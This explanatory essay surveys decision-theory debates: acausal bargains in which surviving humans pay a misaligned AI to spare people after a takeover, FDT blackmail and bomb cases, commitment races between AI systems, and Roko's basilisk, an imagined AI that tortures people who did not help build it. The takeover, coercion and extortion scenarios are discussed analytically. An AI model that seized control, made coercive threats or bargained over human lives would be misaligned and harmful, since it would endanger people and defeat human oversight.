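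The bargain can therefore work even if f is very small, but it is much more sensitive to h. At Matolcsi's upper figure for the cost, humans who keep control in one world in a million would have to pledge 1 per cent of everything they own. If they keep control in one world in a hundred million, they would have to pledge all of it, and if they keep control any less often, even that would not be enough.

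### How many worlds have anyone to pay

Soares thinks h could be far too low. He points out that giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control is different from believing that humans keep control in 20 per cent of the branches that split off from now. The outcome may already be settled by facts that all those branches share, such as how hard alignment is. Humans would then keep control in nearly all of the branches or in nearly none, and we don't know which. If it is nearly none, almost nobody will be able to make the payment when people most need it.

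Soares often used the figure 2^−75, or about one in 38 sextillion. If survivors are rarer than that, they could not get even one star for each lost world by trading everything they had. He called this a threshold, not an estimate, though he guessed that branches that split off in the last few years would fall below it.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that this is hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. Whether a particular researcher is born, or loses a week to illness, depends on chance events that differ between branches. If one researcher's work improves humanity's odds by even one in ten billion, the branches where humanity survives can't be much rarer than that. This is a good argument against the 2^−75 estimate, but it doesn't make the bargain workable. At one in ten billion, survivors who gave away everything could not make up for a single year's delay, even at Ord's lower figure.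 Matolcsi conceded that the trade would already be difficult at one in a billion.

His better answer was to count from an earlier date. The payers need only be similar enough to us to have had the same idea, so he saw no reason to exclude branches that split off 200 years ago. Soares agreed that a split fifty years ago would probably be early enough to include survivors, because different people would have been born. But he expected those survivors to care less about us and to have many other lost worlds to rescue. The number of lost worlds is already included in h, so the remaining objection concerns f, that is, whether near-strangers would pay.

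Greenblatt argued that civilisations would have agreed to rescue each other before knowing how things would turn out. He imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI. If each promises to rescue the others, everyone dies only if all three fail, so each planet's risk of extinction falls from one half to one eighth. He thought the inhabitants would gladly give up a thousandth of their future resources for this protection. Soares compared the arrangement to sharing health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. He argued that a competent civilisation that thinks a little longer will discover that it doesn't need the insurance.

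FDT is meant to recommend keeping the promise even then, since the planets would all have chosen the policy beforehand. Soares's other objection, that failures may be correlated, is harder to answer. If the three planets always succeed or fail together, the promise never saves anyone and the risk stays at one half.

### Who would keep the promise

The survivors would have to honor the bargain after the danger had passed. One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that nobody today can bind them to it, and compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. The commenter doubted it, because a rich person today hardly misses the money, whereas people who value each additional galaxy as much as the last would care about every one they gave up.

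Matolcsi has the same worry about himself. Under the bargain, humans give up ten planets in one world to keep one planet in another, which is a bad deal for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible. He makes it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he fears that he will care less once they are safe. Other commenters suggested that survivors could re-create the lost people in their own universe instead of bargaining with the AI.

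After this exchange, Matolcsi weakened his promise. He said that if humanity succeeded and he lived to see it, he would remember how frightening the earlier period had been. If no serious new objection had appeared by then, he would argue for the scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

The bargain may work even if nothing binds survivors to honour the pledge, as long as enough of them are likely to want to. If the AI sees only a 1 per cent chance that they will hand over the promised one ten-thousandth of a world's resources, the pledge is still worth a millionth of those resources to it, a hundred times Matolcsi's upper figure for a year's delay.

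### Whether the AI could tell

The AI also has to work out what its possible simulators want. Soares asked why they should reward kindness to humans rather than, say, skill at making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of people who feared an AI takeover have an obvious reason to test for that kindness. He wrote the post partly so that a future AI would read it as evidence that they might run such a test.

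A related difficulty is that AIs will want different things, so the survivors need to offer rewards that suit each of them. Matolcsi suggests that they choose which goals to serve at random, in proportion to how often AIs have them. If a tenth of the AIs that take over want gold obelisks, a tenth of the rewards go to building obelisks, and each kind of AI does as well as it would if there were only one kind. Soares objected that the survivors would waste nearly all their rewards on plausible AIs that never existed. Matolcsi offered him a $100 bet, to be settled by judges, and while they were drafting the terms Soares conceded that this objection was wrong. Survivors could, for example, watch real alien species until one was about to launch a dangerous AI. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was being watched would then have a reason to accept the offer. But Soares thought the scheme now amounted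 to hoping that aliens would buy humans from the AI, possibly for unpleasant reasons.

Greenblatt's objection about timing seems more serious. The AI must make its biggest concessions during the takeover and just after it, before it is good at predicting distant civilisations. If the reward those civilisations would give doesn't affect its early behaviour, they have no reason to give it. Influencing the takeover would also take much more than one ten-millionth of the AI's resources. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but he admits that an AI would still use nuclear weapons if they improved its chance of winning.

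The AI may also ignore the offer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if an acausal theory recommends the best choices by its own standard, agents who follow it may not gain more resources or become more common.

Greenblatt's estimates in the Redwood Research notes reflect these doubts. If AI takes over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive and that this would be enough to protect most of them from its industrial expansion. The motive could come from acausal payment, but also from slight kindness or from trade with aliens the AI actually meets. One reader put the chance at about 1 per cent that it would come from trade with surviving humans in other branches. Such wide differences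 are unsurprising because nobody has measured h or f.

### Norms in place of deals

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that one-to-one deals are the wrong focus. He thinks a civilisation would do better to produce what many distant civilisations value than to please a single partner, and better still to help settle which norms they all follow. He also thinks simulation is an inefficient way to reach agreement. If A and B simulate each other, the simulations never end, whereas a proof about the other side can be short.

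Critch's example is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose the civilisations are disposed so that □(□x → x) → x is provable. In words, they all keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of everyone's keeping it would be correct. The lemma shows that they do keep it:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, so a proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x.
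2. By the supposition, a proof of □x → x guarantees x. Therefore □x → x.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of □x → x, so by the supposition, x is true.

The lemma does not require the parties to simulate each other, but it applies only to civilisations that already have the right disposition. It does not cover an AI that would break the norm no matter what it could prove.

Critch expects the most widely shared norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent before crossing it, so aliens should ask before visiting Earth. He thinks moral philosophy has long been working out such norms, and that they favour honesty, nonviolence and charity. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *acausal normalcy* had reached similar conclusions through ECL.

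A later reviewer of Critch's post doubted that cosmic norms would closely resemble human morality, since most civilisations might, for all we know, hate logarithmic spirals. The norms also might not protect us, because powerful agents may feel no need to be nice to weaker ones, and humanity's treatment of animals may already count as defection. Critch himself doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, so he offers no solution to the danger of a takeover.

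### What to do now

All of them still want to prevent a takeover. Matolcsi wants people to do this by ordinary means and sees the bargain as a partial defence for worlds where they fail. Greenblatt doesn't think his estimates should change anyone's actions much, and Critch calls AI safety a straightforward priority. The formula also supports prevention, because raising h from 1 to 2 per cent saves some worlds directly and roughly doubles what the survivors can offer each world that is still lost.

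Matolcsi and Soares disagree about what to tell the public. Matolcsi wants people to stop saying that an AI takeover would be more than 80 per cent likely to kill literally everyone, or to explain why his argument fails. Soares is often willing to add that aliens might buy copies of our minds, but he doesn't think every warning needs that caveat, just as advice to wear a seat belt needn't mention exotic theories of immortality. Matolcsi answers that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should also say whether they would give up a billionth of humanity's future resources to save the children.

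## Refusing threats whatever the cost

The bargain with a future AI would reward it for sparing people, whereas a blackmailer offers only to hold back a harm she has arranged herself. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends being the kind of agent who refuses to give in. A blackmailer who predicts refusal has no reason to make the threat, so people who would refuse should rarely be threatened. The argument is much harder to accept when a threat arrives anyway.

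### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and you $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. Because she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. The program then notifies you by letter.

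Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which makes them safe targets. Both would gladly have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) refuses without being bound. Even after receiving the letter, she asks what would have happened if her decision procedure led to refusal, and concludes that she would probably never have received a letter.

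Suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and threatens a refuser with probability e. Someone whose policy is to pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. Someone whose policy is to refuse loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy only if

e < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.1 per cent

At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, refusers lose $900 on average, so a follower of FDT refuses, even if she knows that her own letter is one of the mistakes. At 0.11 per cent, refusers lose $1,100, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip.)

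FDT therefore does not tell people to refuse every threat. If a blackmailer threatens payers with probability p and refusers with probability r, refusing is the better policy when

r / p < demand / harm

In this case, refusing has to make you more than a thousand times less likely to get the letter. Few real blackmailers can be that discriminating. A follower of CDT can also refuse for ordinary reasons, since a blackmailer who gets her money may ask for more and other people may hear that you pay.

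Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter that contains no threat. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor who knows the truth writes to ask for $1,000. She explains that she sends this letter only if the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. A follower of EDT pays, because paying is proof that the house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. Both policies carry the same chance t of termites, but the payer also loses (1 − t) × $1,000 on average to the letter writer. This is a problem for anyone who relies on EDT to justify cooperating with distant civilisations, because the same rule makes them easy to exploit with well-chosen good news.

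### Standing still for the bear

The blogger Ziz LaSota, who later fell out with much of the rationalist community, devised a life-and-death case in *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear*. An emperor enjoys watching his pet bear chase and kill people. He has captured you, and you think you have a 25 per cent chance of escaping if you run. Poor chases spoil the bear's training, so he would rather free anyone who won't run. You shout that you will stand still and bare your throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99 per cent accuracy, studies yours, says you won't stand still, and opens the cage.

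If your policy is to stand still, you survive 99 per cent of the time, because the emperor reads you correctly and lets you go. The other 1 per cent of the time he misreads you, and you die. If your policy is to run, he releases the bear 99 per cent of the time and you escape from a quarter of those chases, which gives 24.75 per cent. He also frees you by mistake 1 per cent of the time, so you survive about 26 per cent of the time in total.

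The emperor needn't be nearly as accurate as the blackmailer for standing to be the better policy. If he is right with probability a, you survive with probability a if you stand and 1 − 0.75a if you run, so standing is better whenever a is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The threshold is lower because a runner who faces the bear has a 75 per cent chance of dying, while someone who pays the blackmailer gives up only a thousandth of what the refuser risks.

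Once the cage is open, however, standing still means certain death, while running gives you a one in four chance of survival. The 99 per cent figure applies to everyone who would stand still, nearly all of whom walk home. FDT judges the policy of standing still by how all of these people fare, while CDT judges the act by what it does for the person facing the bear. Learning more about the emperor won't settle which standard is right.

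LaSota thought that keeping to the policy required believing that it works: "You must actually believe integrity collapses timelines." Collapsing a timeline here means preventing a course of events by being someone who would not go along with it. On LaSota's account, people often adopt a principle by attaching pride or some other small reward to it, and abandon it when the stakes are high enough. LaSota contrasted this with firing a gun at a charging bear, which takes no willpower because people believe that guns work.

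The comparison with the gun fails once the cage opens, because a gun can still stop the charging bear. A disposition to stand still could only have protected you earlier, by influencing the emperor, and you now know that it didn't.

It is also hard to know your own policy. Suppose you were 90 per cent sure, before the emperor looked at you, that you would stand still. Out of 1,000 people like you, 900 would stand and 100 would run. The emperor would open the cage for 9 of those who would stand and 99 of those who would run. If he opens it for you, you should therefore think there is about a 92 per cent chance that you will run. Most people who say they would die for a policy have much less evidence about themselves than they think, and the policy protects only those who really would die for it.

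LaSota applied the same reasoning to an election in which one candidate is more likely to start a nuclear war. You have the deciding vote. The safer candidate knows that you would never vote for the riskier one, and so helps the riskier one win the other party's nomination. The chance of nuclear war is 10 per cent if the riskier candidate takes office and 1 per cent otherwise. If you vote for the safer candidate, the riskier one still has a 25 per cent chance of winning. LaSota concluded that you should vote for the riskier candidate, because doing otherwise would be giving in to blackmail.

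LaSota puts the risk of war after a vote for the safer candidate at 2.5 per cent, but including the 1 per cent risk under that candidate raises it to 3.25 per cent. As a policy, refusal is better if the safer candidate would misjudge a refuser less than a quarter of the time. After the nomination, though, refusing raises the risk of war from 3.25 to 10 per cent. Unlike the refuser in the bear case, who risks only her own life, this voter risks everyone's, including the lives of people who never agreed to the policy.

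### Refusing to pay one dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the blackmail case, exposure would ruin you and the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1. She predicts people extremely well but not infallibly. You are certain you will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because you already have been, so it doesn't matter to him that refusers are rarely blackmailed.

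One reader replied that FDT does pay if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. Schwarz answered that FDT still refuses at some level of reliability, and that this is enough for his objection. He is right, although no actual blackmailer is likely to be that reliable.

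Another defender of FDT argued that the story doesn't specify whether you are the real victim or a hypothetical version of her that the blackmailer imagines when making the prediction, and that if you refuse, you are very likely the hypothetical one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz concedes that his example isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He is more interested in the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer left alone. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should count those people too. But such an engineer would also avoid FDT in a world where somebody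 punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares set such worlds aside as unfair, because the outcome there depends on how an agent decides and not only on what it does. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

Schwarz also argues that FDT can make people worse off when nobody is threatening them. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. On Schwarz's reading, FDT therefore tells you to have children, which leaves you worse off than a follower of CDT. Defenders reply that your father can't have faced the same problem, because his existence didn't depend on his choice as yours does. If it did, the same would have to be true of his father, and so on without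 end. Schwarz answers that you only need reason to believe the choices were the same. It is hard to say who is right without an agreed method for imagining that FDT gave different advice.

Schwarz's best point may be that people can get the benefits of refusing threats without FDT. If a man is so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay, he should refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows about his pride will leave him alone. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about what happens to other people, and he notes that a desire for revenge also protects against blackmail. So when someone refuses a threat despite serious harm to themselves, that is little evidence that they reasoned acausally.

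In a later comment on the bear post, LaSota called vengeance "basically the natural prototypical instance of using TDT", the forerunner of FDT. Both remarks connect vengeance with deterrence, but FDT supports retaliation only where the prospect of it would have changed the other person's behavior, which an angry person may not check before retaliating.

### The bomb

In September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. It included a case that has become the standard objection to the theory. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying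 she had predicted that you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

FDT tells you to take the left box even though you can see the bomb in it and will burn to death. As a policy, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, which is a good deal for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People run much greater risks to save $100.

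MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the option with the best one. He thinks any acceptable decision theory must satisfy it. The case rules out the usual reasons for refusing to pay, such as reputation, future encounters and the effect on other people.

Abram Demski, who works on FDT and related theories, replied in the comments that you should judge a choice by the probabilities that held before you saw the boxes. Losing a bet taken at excellent odds does not show that the bet was unwise. Demski also thinks a decision problem is incomplete without an account of how people come to be in it. In this problem, people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb.

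A gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, but the person looking at the bomb has not yet lost anything and can still pay $100 to take the right box. Demski's comparison with gambling counts against her only if we assume that she placed her bet earlier, by being the kind of person she is, and has to honour it now.

MacAskill has another objection to judging by earlier probabilities. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and found that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best plan beforehand was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer. In this case, following the best plan and using your new information lead to the same choice. The choices differ only when someone has already acted on a prediction of how you would use the information.

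Another commenter asked what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, a person who sees a bomb is in a different situation, and she should take the right box even under a policy-based theory. If it saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking the left box might save the real person. But someone who cares only about herself, and not about other copies of her, takes the right box, because her choice matters to her only if she is real. On this view, the disagreement over the bomb case is partly about whether she cares about her copies.

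MacAskill also questions how often FDT would recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might have noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and base her forecast on your nationality. She isn't running your decision procedure, so FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, starts by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. The paper can assume this in a thought experiment, but most human blackmailers probably choose victims by their wealth, their fears and how similar people have behaved. If that is all they use, FDT gives the victim no special reason to refuse.

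Demski allows that nationality might be linked to how people reason, perhaps because some Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale. If so, choosing differently would be correlated with those Scots choosing differently too, but the effect might be too small to change the forecast.

MacAskill prefers to judge people and acts separately, using CDT for both. On his view, it may be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, because others can often tell what you are like, but it may still be wrong to refuse once a threat has arrived. He compares this with a consequentialist who does more good by being a loyal friend than by calculating the effects of every kindness. His view explains most of FDT's appeal without claims about controlling the past. The drawback is that the best kind of person will sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing. Demski thinks a good theory should not judge people and acts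 separately, since the best policies should recommend the best acts.

### Whether the choice begins when the letter arrives

One LessWrong critic of FDT, who also claims that this kind of reasoning has led people to their deaths, says its defenders reason from a point before the blackmail letter arrives. By the time you choose, you already have the letter. There may be many worlds in which a refuser never gets one, but you aren't in any of them. To make the point clearer, the critic replaces the embarrassing secret with a curse that will kill both you and the blackmailer unless you pay $1,000. If you refuse, you die, and the only people who could benefit are versions of you whom the blackmailer never threatened.

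Defenders reply that this confuses the order of events with the order in which they depend on one another. The emperor opens the cage before you run, but he opens it because you are going to run. They add that if you treat everything that has already happened as settled, anyone can exploit you by acting first and making sure you know. That is a good reason to want a different disposition, but less clearly a reason to act on it once deterrence has failed.

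A threat is also evidence about who sent it. Imagine 100 blackmailers, of whom 99 predict perfectly who would pay and threaten only those people, while one threatens everybody. Someone who always refuses hears only from the last one. Her refusal doesn't deter him, so she would like to make an exception for him. To do so safely, she needs separate evidence that he is indiscriminate, such as news that he has sent the same letter to the whole town. If she instead paid whenever a letter arrived, reasoning that only he would have written, the other 99 would foresee this and write to her too.

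If she can't tell the blackmailers apart, she must choose one policy for all of them. Paying costs her $1,000 per blackmailer. If even one in a hundred is indiscriminate, refusing costs her $10,000 on average, because that one costs her $1,000,000, so FDT recommends paying them all.

A LessWrong-style defence from July 2026, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, tries to avoid the dispute about what is rational. Everyone agrees that it is useful to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. The post suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to. If you later face the bomb, you burn to keep your past self's commitment, even if the act is irrational by ordinary standards. In a long imagined version of this scene, the narrator weeps, reaches for the safe box and cannot take it.

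This makes the choice easier to understand, and the post admits that whether anyone could carry it out is an empirical question. But a resolution protects you only if you would keep it at the sight of the bomb, and keeping it may kill you if the predictor makes a mistake.

### Refusing just often enough

A victim can refuse a threat with a probability just high enough to make it unprofitable, rather than always giving in or always refusing. Mikhail Samin explains this approach in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. He takes it from Yudkowsky's online fiction *planecrash*.

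The approach is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts any offer tends to get very little, while one who rejects every unfair offer loses money whenever she and the proposer disagree about what is fair. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, or 83 per cent. If he offers $1 and keeps $9, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/9, or about 55 per cent. In both cases he expects a little less than $5, so he can't gain by being unfair.

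The rejection has to be final. Suppose the proposer first offers to keep $9, she accepts half the time, and he offers an even split whenever she refuses. He averages $7, more than the $5 he would get by offering an even split at the start. But real bargainers sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer, such as new information, and a responder may not be able to tell those cases from exploitation.

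The same method works for the blackmail letter. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if you pay and loses $1,000,000 if you don't. If you refuse one time in a thousand, she gains $999 and loses $1,000 on average, so sending the letter costs her a dollar. If she sends it by mistake, you lose about $2,000 on average, far less than the $1,000,000 you would lose if you always refused. Refusing one time in a thousand is therefore better than always paying even if she sends the letter by mistake almost half the time, whereas always refusing is better than always paying only if her error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

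A person can often deter a threat without being willing to refuse whatever the consequences. This works only if the threatener can estimate the person's chance of refusing and would lose something by carrying out the threat. If the threatener would lose nothing, making the threat is profitable unless the person is certain to refuse.

The comments on Samin's post distinguish threats from announcements of what someone would do anyway. A bank that says it will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage is not threatening you in this sense, because repossession is in its own interest. If you refuse to pay, you will lose the house. Similarly, you should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards your car, because it will keep rolling whatever you do. But if you always give way to things that don't respond to your choices, other people have a reason to make themselves unresponsive, or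 to send an employee with no authority to negotiate.

Legal punishment is harder to classify, which matters to anyone who might treat an arrest as extortion. Samin suggested that threats of punishment made only to deter would not work on smarter people. A reader objected that a state has an interest in punishing one offender to discourage others, so a clever person should still take the threat seriously. The objection seems right, because a police force doesn't decide whether to enforce the law by predicting how one suspect will respond, and one person's readiness to resist has little effect on its general policy.

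### Commitment races

If a victim gains by committing to refuse a threat whatever happens, a threatener can use the same reasoning and commit to carrying it out whatever happens. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made this point in reply to Samin, and doubted that FDT-like reasoning alone would prevent threats. Some factors may favour victims, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but others may favour threateners.

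*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both sides try to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices will be both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. Being first depends on what an agent knows, not on clock time. Agents who have never met can reason about one another, and an agent is too late if it works out the other's commitment before making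 its own. This pressures each agent to commit before it has thought carefully.

His example is two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they must divide 10 units of some resource, and A can use all 10 but B can use only 5. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets 6⅔ and B gets 3⅓. If A commits to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, together they demand 11⅔ of the 10 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war even though both only meant to resist unfair treatment.

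Refusing only some of the time would reduce the damage. If B accepted A's demand for 6⅔ units slightly less than three quarters of the time, A would expect no more than the 5 units that B thinks fair, and they would fight only about a quarter of the time. Samin thinks that capable agents would use strategies like this and avoid commitment races. Kokotajlo is less confident, because an AI might bind itself before working out such a strategy. An AI could also rewrite its own code to make far more credible and more drastic commitments than people can.

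Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem was serious, but a year later he considered it one of the most important things to think about. When he first learned of policy-based decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on. He was later glad he had been unable to make that commitment binding.

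## Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI. A LessWrong user called Roko proposed it in July 2010. In the usual telling, a superintelligent AI tortures everyone who foresaw it and did not help create it. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" applied the idea to an image that harms anyone who sees it. LessWrong users borrowed the name because, if Roko was right, hearing his argument puts a person in danger.

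### What Roko posted

Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and he wrote for its donors. The fullest account of his posts is the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong. On 22 July he described the burden on altruists who want to give everything to the cause without neglecting the people they love. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

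His post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", added a worse problem, this time involving the AI that the institute hoped to build. That AI would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko raised the possibility that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity, but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income. People who had ignored the subject would live in a world of plenty, while perhaps the least generous half of the donors suffered. Anyone who gave more because of this possibility would be even more likely to be punished. Roko called the punishment unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

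Roko offered the trick in the title as a way for donors to meet their side of the bargain. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket will therefore win in some branch. Roko suggested that if she has firmly resolved to give all her winnings to AI research, she has done her part for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure". The post also discussed trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, an idea close to Matolcsi's later bargain.

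The AI seems to have little reason to accept the ticket. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. Averaged over all the branches, it raises 50 cents for research, half of what donating the dollar directly would raise. The trick helps only if a fortune in one branch can buy something that the same sum spread over many branches cannot, or if the AI cares more about the donor's resolve than about the money.

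One commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob, and that the institute should replace CEV with a goal that couldn't lead an AI to threaten the people trying to reduce existential risk. Many later accounts missed this. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who wrote about the affair when the ban ended in 2015, stressed that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. He also noted that critics who described the post as a fundraising device never cited anybody who had used it that way.

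### The argument in steps

LessWrong's wiki entry on the basilisk explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob lives after Alice and is a program that does things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read his source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have no choice but to pay.

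The threat fails if Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT). Punishing Alice cannot change what she did, so he would not punish her, and Alice could learn this from his code. The threat may work if he follows timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). Alice's accurate model of Bob is in effect a copy of him, so his decision and her forecast of it are linked, much like the choices of the software twins.

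With the future AI in Bob's place and a potential donor in Alice's, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity will one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues what humanity wants.
2. About 150,000 people die every day, many of whom the AI could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have hurried.
3. Some of those people foresee what the AI would do to them, and this moves them to give more. (This requires dependence.)
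4. The AI can find out who foresaw it and how much each of them gave. (Recognition.)
5. It punishes those who gave too little, although by then their choices are in the past. (Follow-through.)
6. These people already care about what will happen to them then, or to simulated copies of them. (Concern for distant outcomes.)
7. Therefore anyone who understands the argument must give everything she can or expect punishment.

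Like any threat, the basilisk offers no mutual gain. Roko thought the first six steps were possible, and he wanted to avoid the conclusion by changing the AI in step 1.

### Whether the AI would carry out the threat

Most of the LessWrong users who replied to Roko objected to step 5, arguing that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use resources and gain it nothing. This objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT, but an agent that follows FDT will sometimes do things that no longer benefit it, such as leaving the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most theories that recommend cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection.

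He saw another obstacle in step 3. The best outcome for a blackmailing AI is that people believe the threat and pay, and that it then saves itself the trouble of punishing anyone. It has a reason to punish only if people could have seen through a bluff. Let p₁ be the chance that a reader helps if the AI really would punish her, and p₀ the chance that she helps if it would only let her think so. Let b be the value of her help to the AI and k the cost of punishing one person. Punishing those who don't help is worthwhile only if

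(p₁ − p₀) × b > (1 − p₁) × k

Suppose 1,000 people read Roko's post and ten of them donate out of fear. If the same ten would have donated to a bluffing AI, p₁ and p₀ are equal and the left-hand side is zero. The AI gets the ten donations either way, so torturing the other 990 people would only leave it worse off.

A believer might reply that torture would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources. That matters only if p₁ is larger than p₀. If a reader's help is worth a million times the resources used to punish her, a difference of about one in a million is enough, but if p₁ and p₀ are equal, punishing her isn't worth any resources at all. So the argument depends on whether a human can tell an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing. Alice can tell with Bob because she has read his code, but nobody has read the code of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. RationalWiki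 compares a person trying to model one to an ant trying to model a human. Yudkowsky said that, as far as he understood the matter, nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

The threat could also make people less likely to help, as the commenter who imagined the mob pointed out. Yudkowsky said that if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people for not helping to create it, he would "just build a different AI instead". If enough people reacted this way, p₁ would be lower than p₀, and an AI with a policy of punishing would be less likely to exist. He also denied that an AI with humane values would use torture, which most people's values condemn.

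The science fiction writer Charles Stross doubted that b would be large. If the AI emerges from a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive now will have contributed to its creation only very indirectly. He compared holding them responsible to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

Other objections concern the simulated copies. To punish the dead, an AI would have to reconstruct them from information that no longer exists. RationalWiki argues that the threat is meaningless to someone who doesn't regard a copy of herself as herself, since she won't feel its pain. That goes a little too far, because she might not want anyone tortured on her account, even a copy. Roko was also writing about current donors, some of whom might expect to be alive when the AI arrives, and it could punish them without making copies.

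### Ignoring the threat, and the other AIs

A reader can also remove the motive for blackmail by ignoring the threat, since a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening people who will not give in. Yudkowsky had already made this point in his first reply to Roko, describing an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. According to the wiki entry, this is still an open problem, and nobody has shown that theories like TDT give in to blackmail either.

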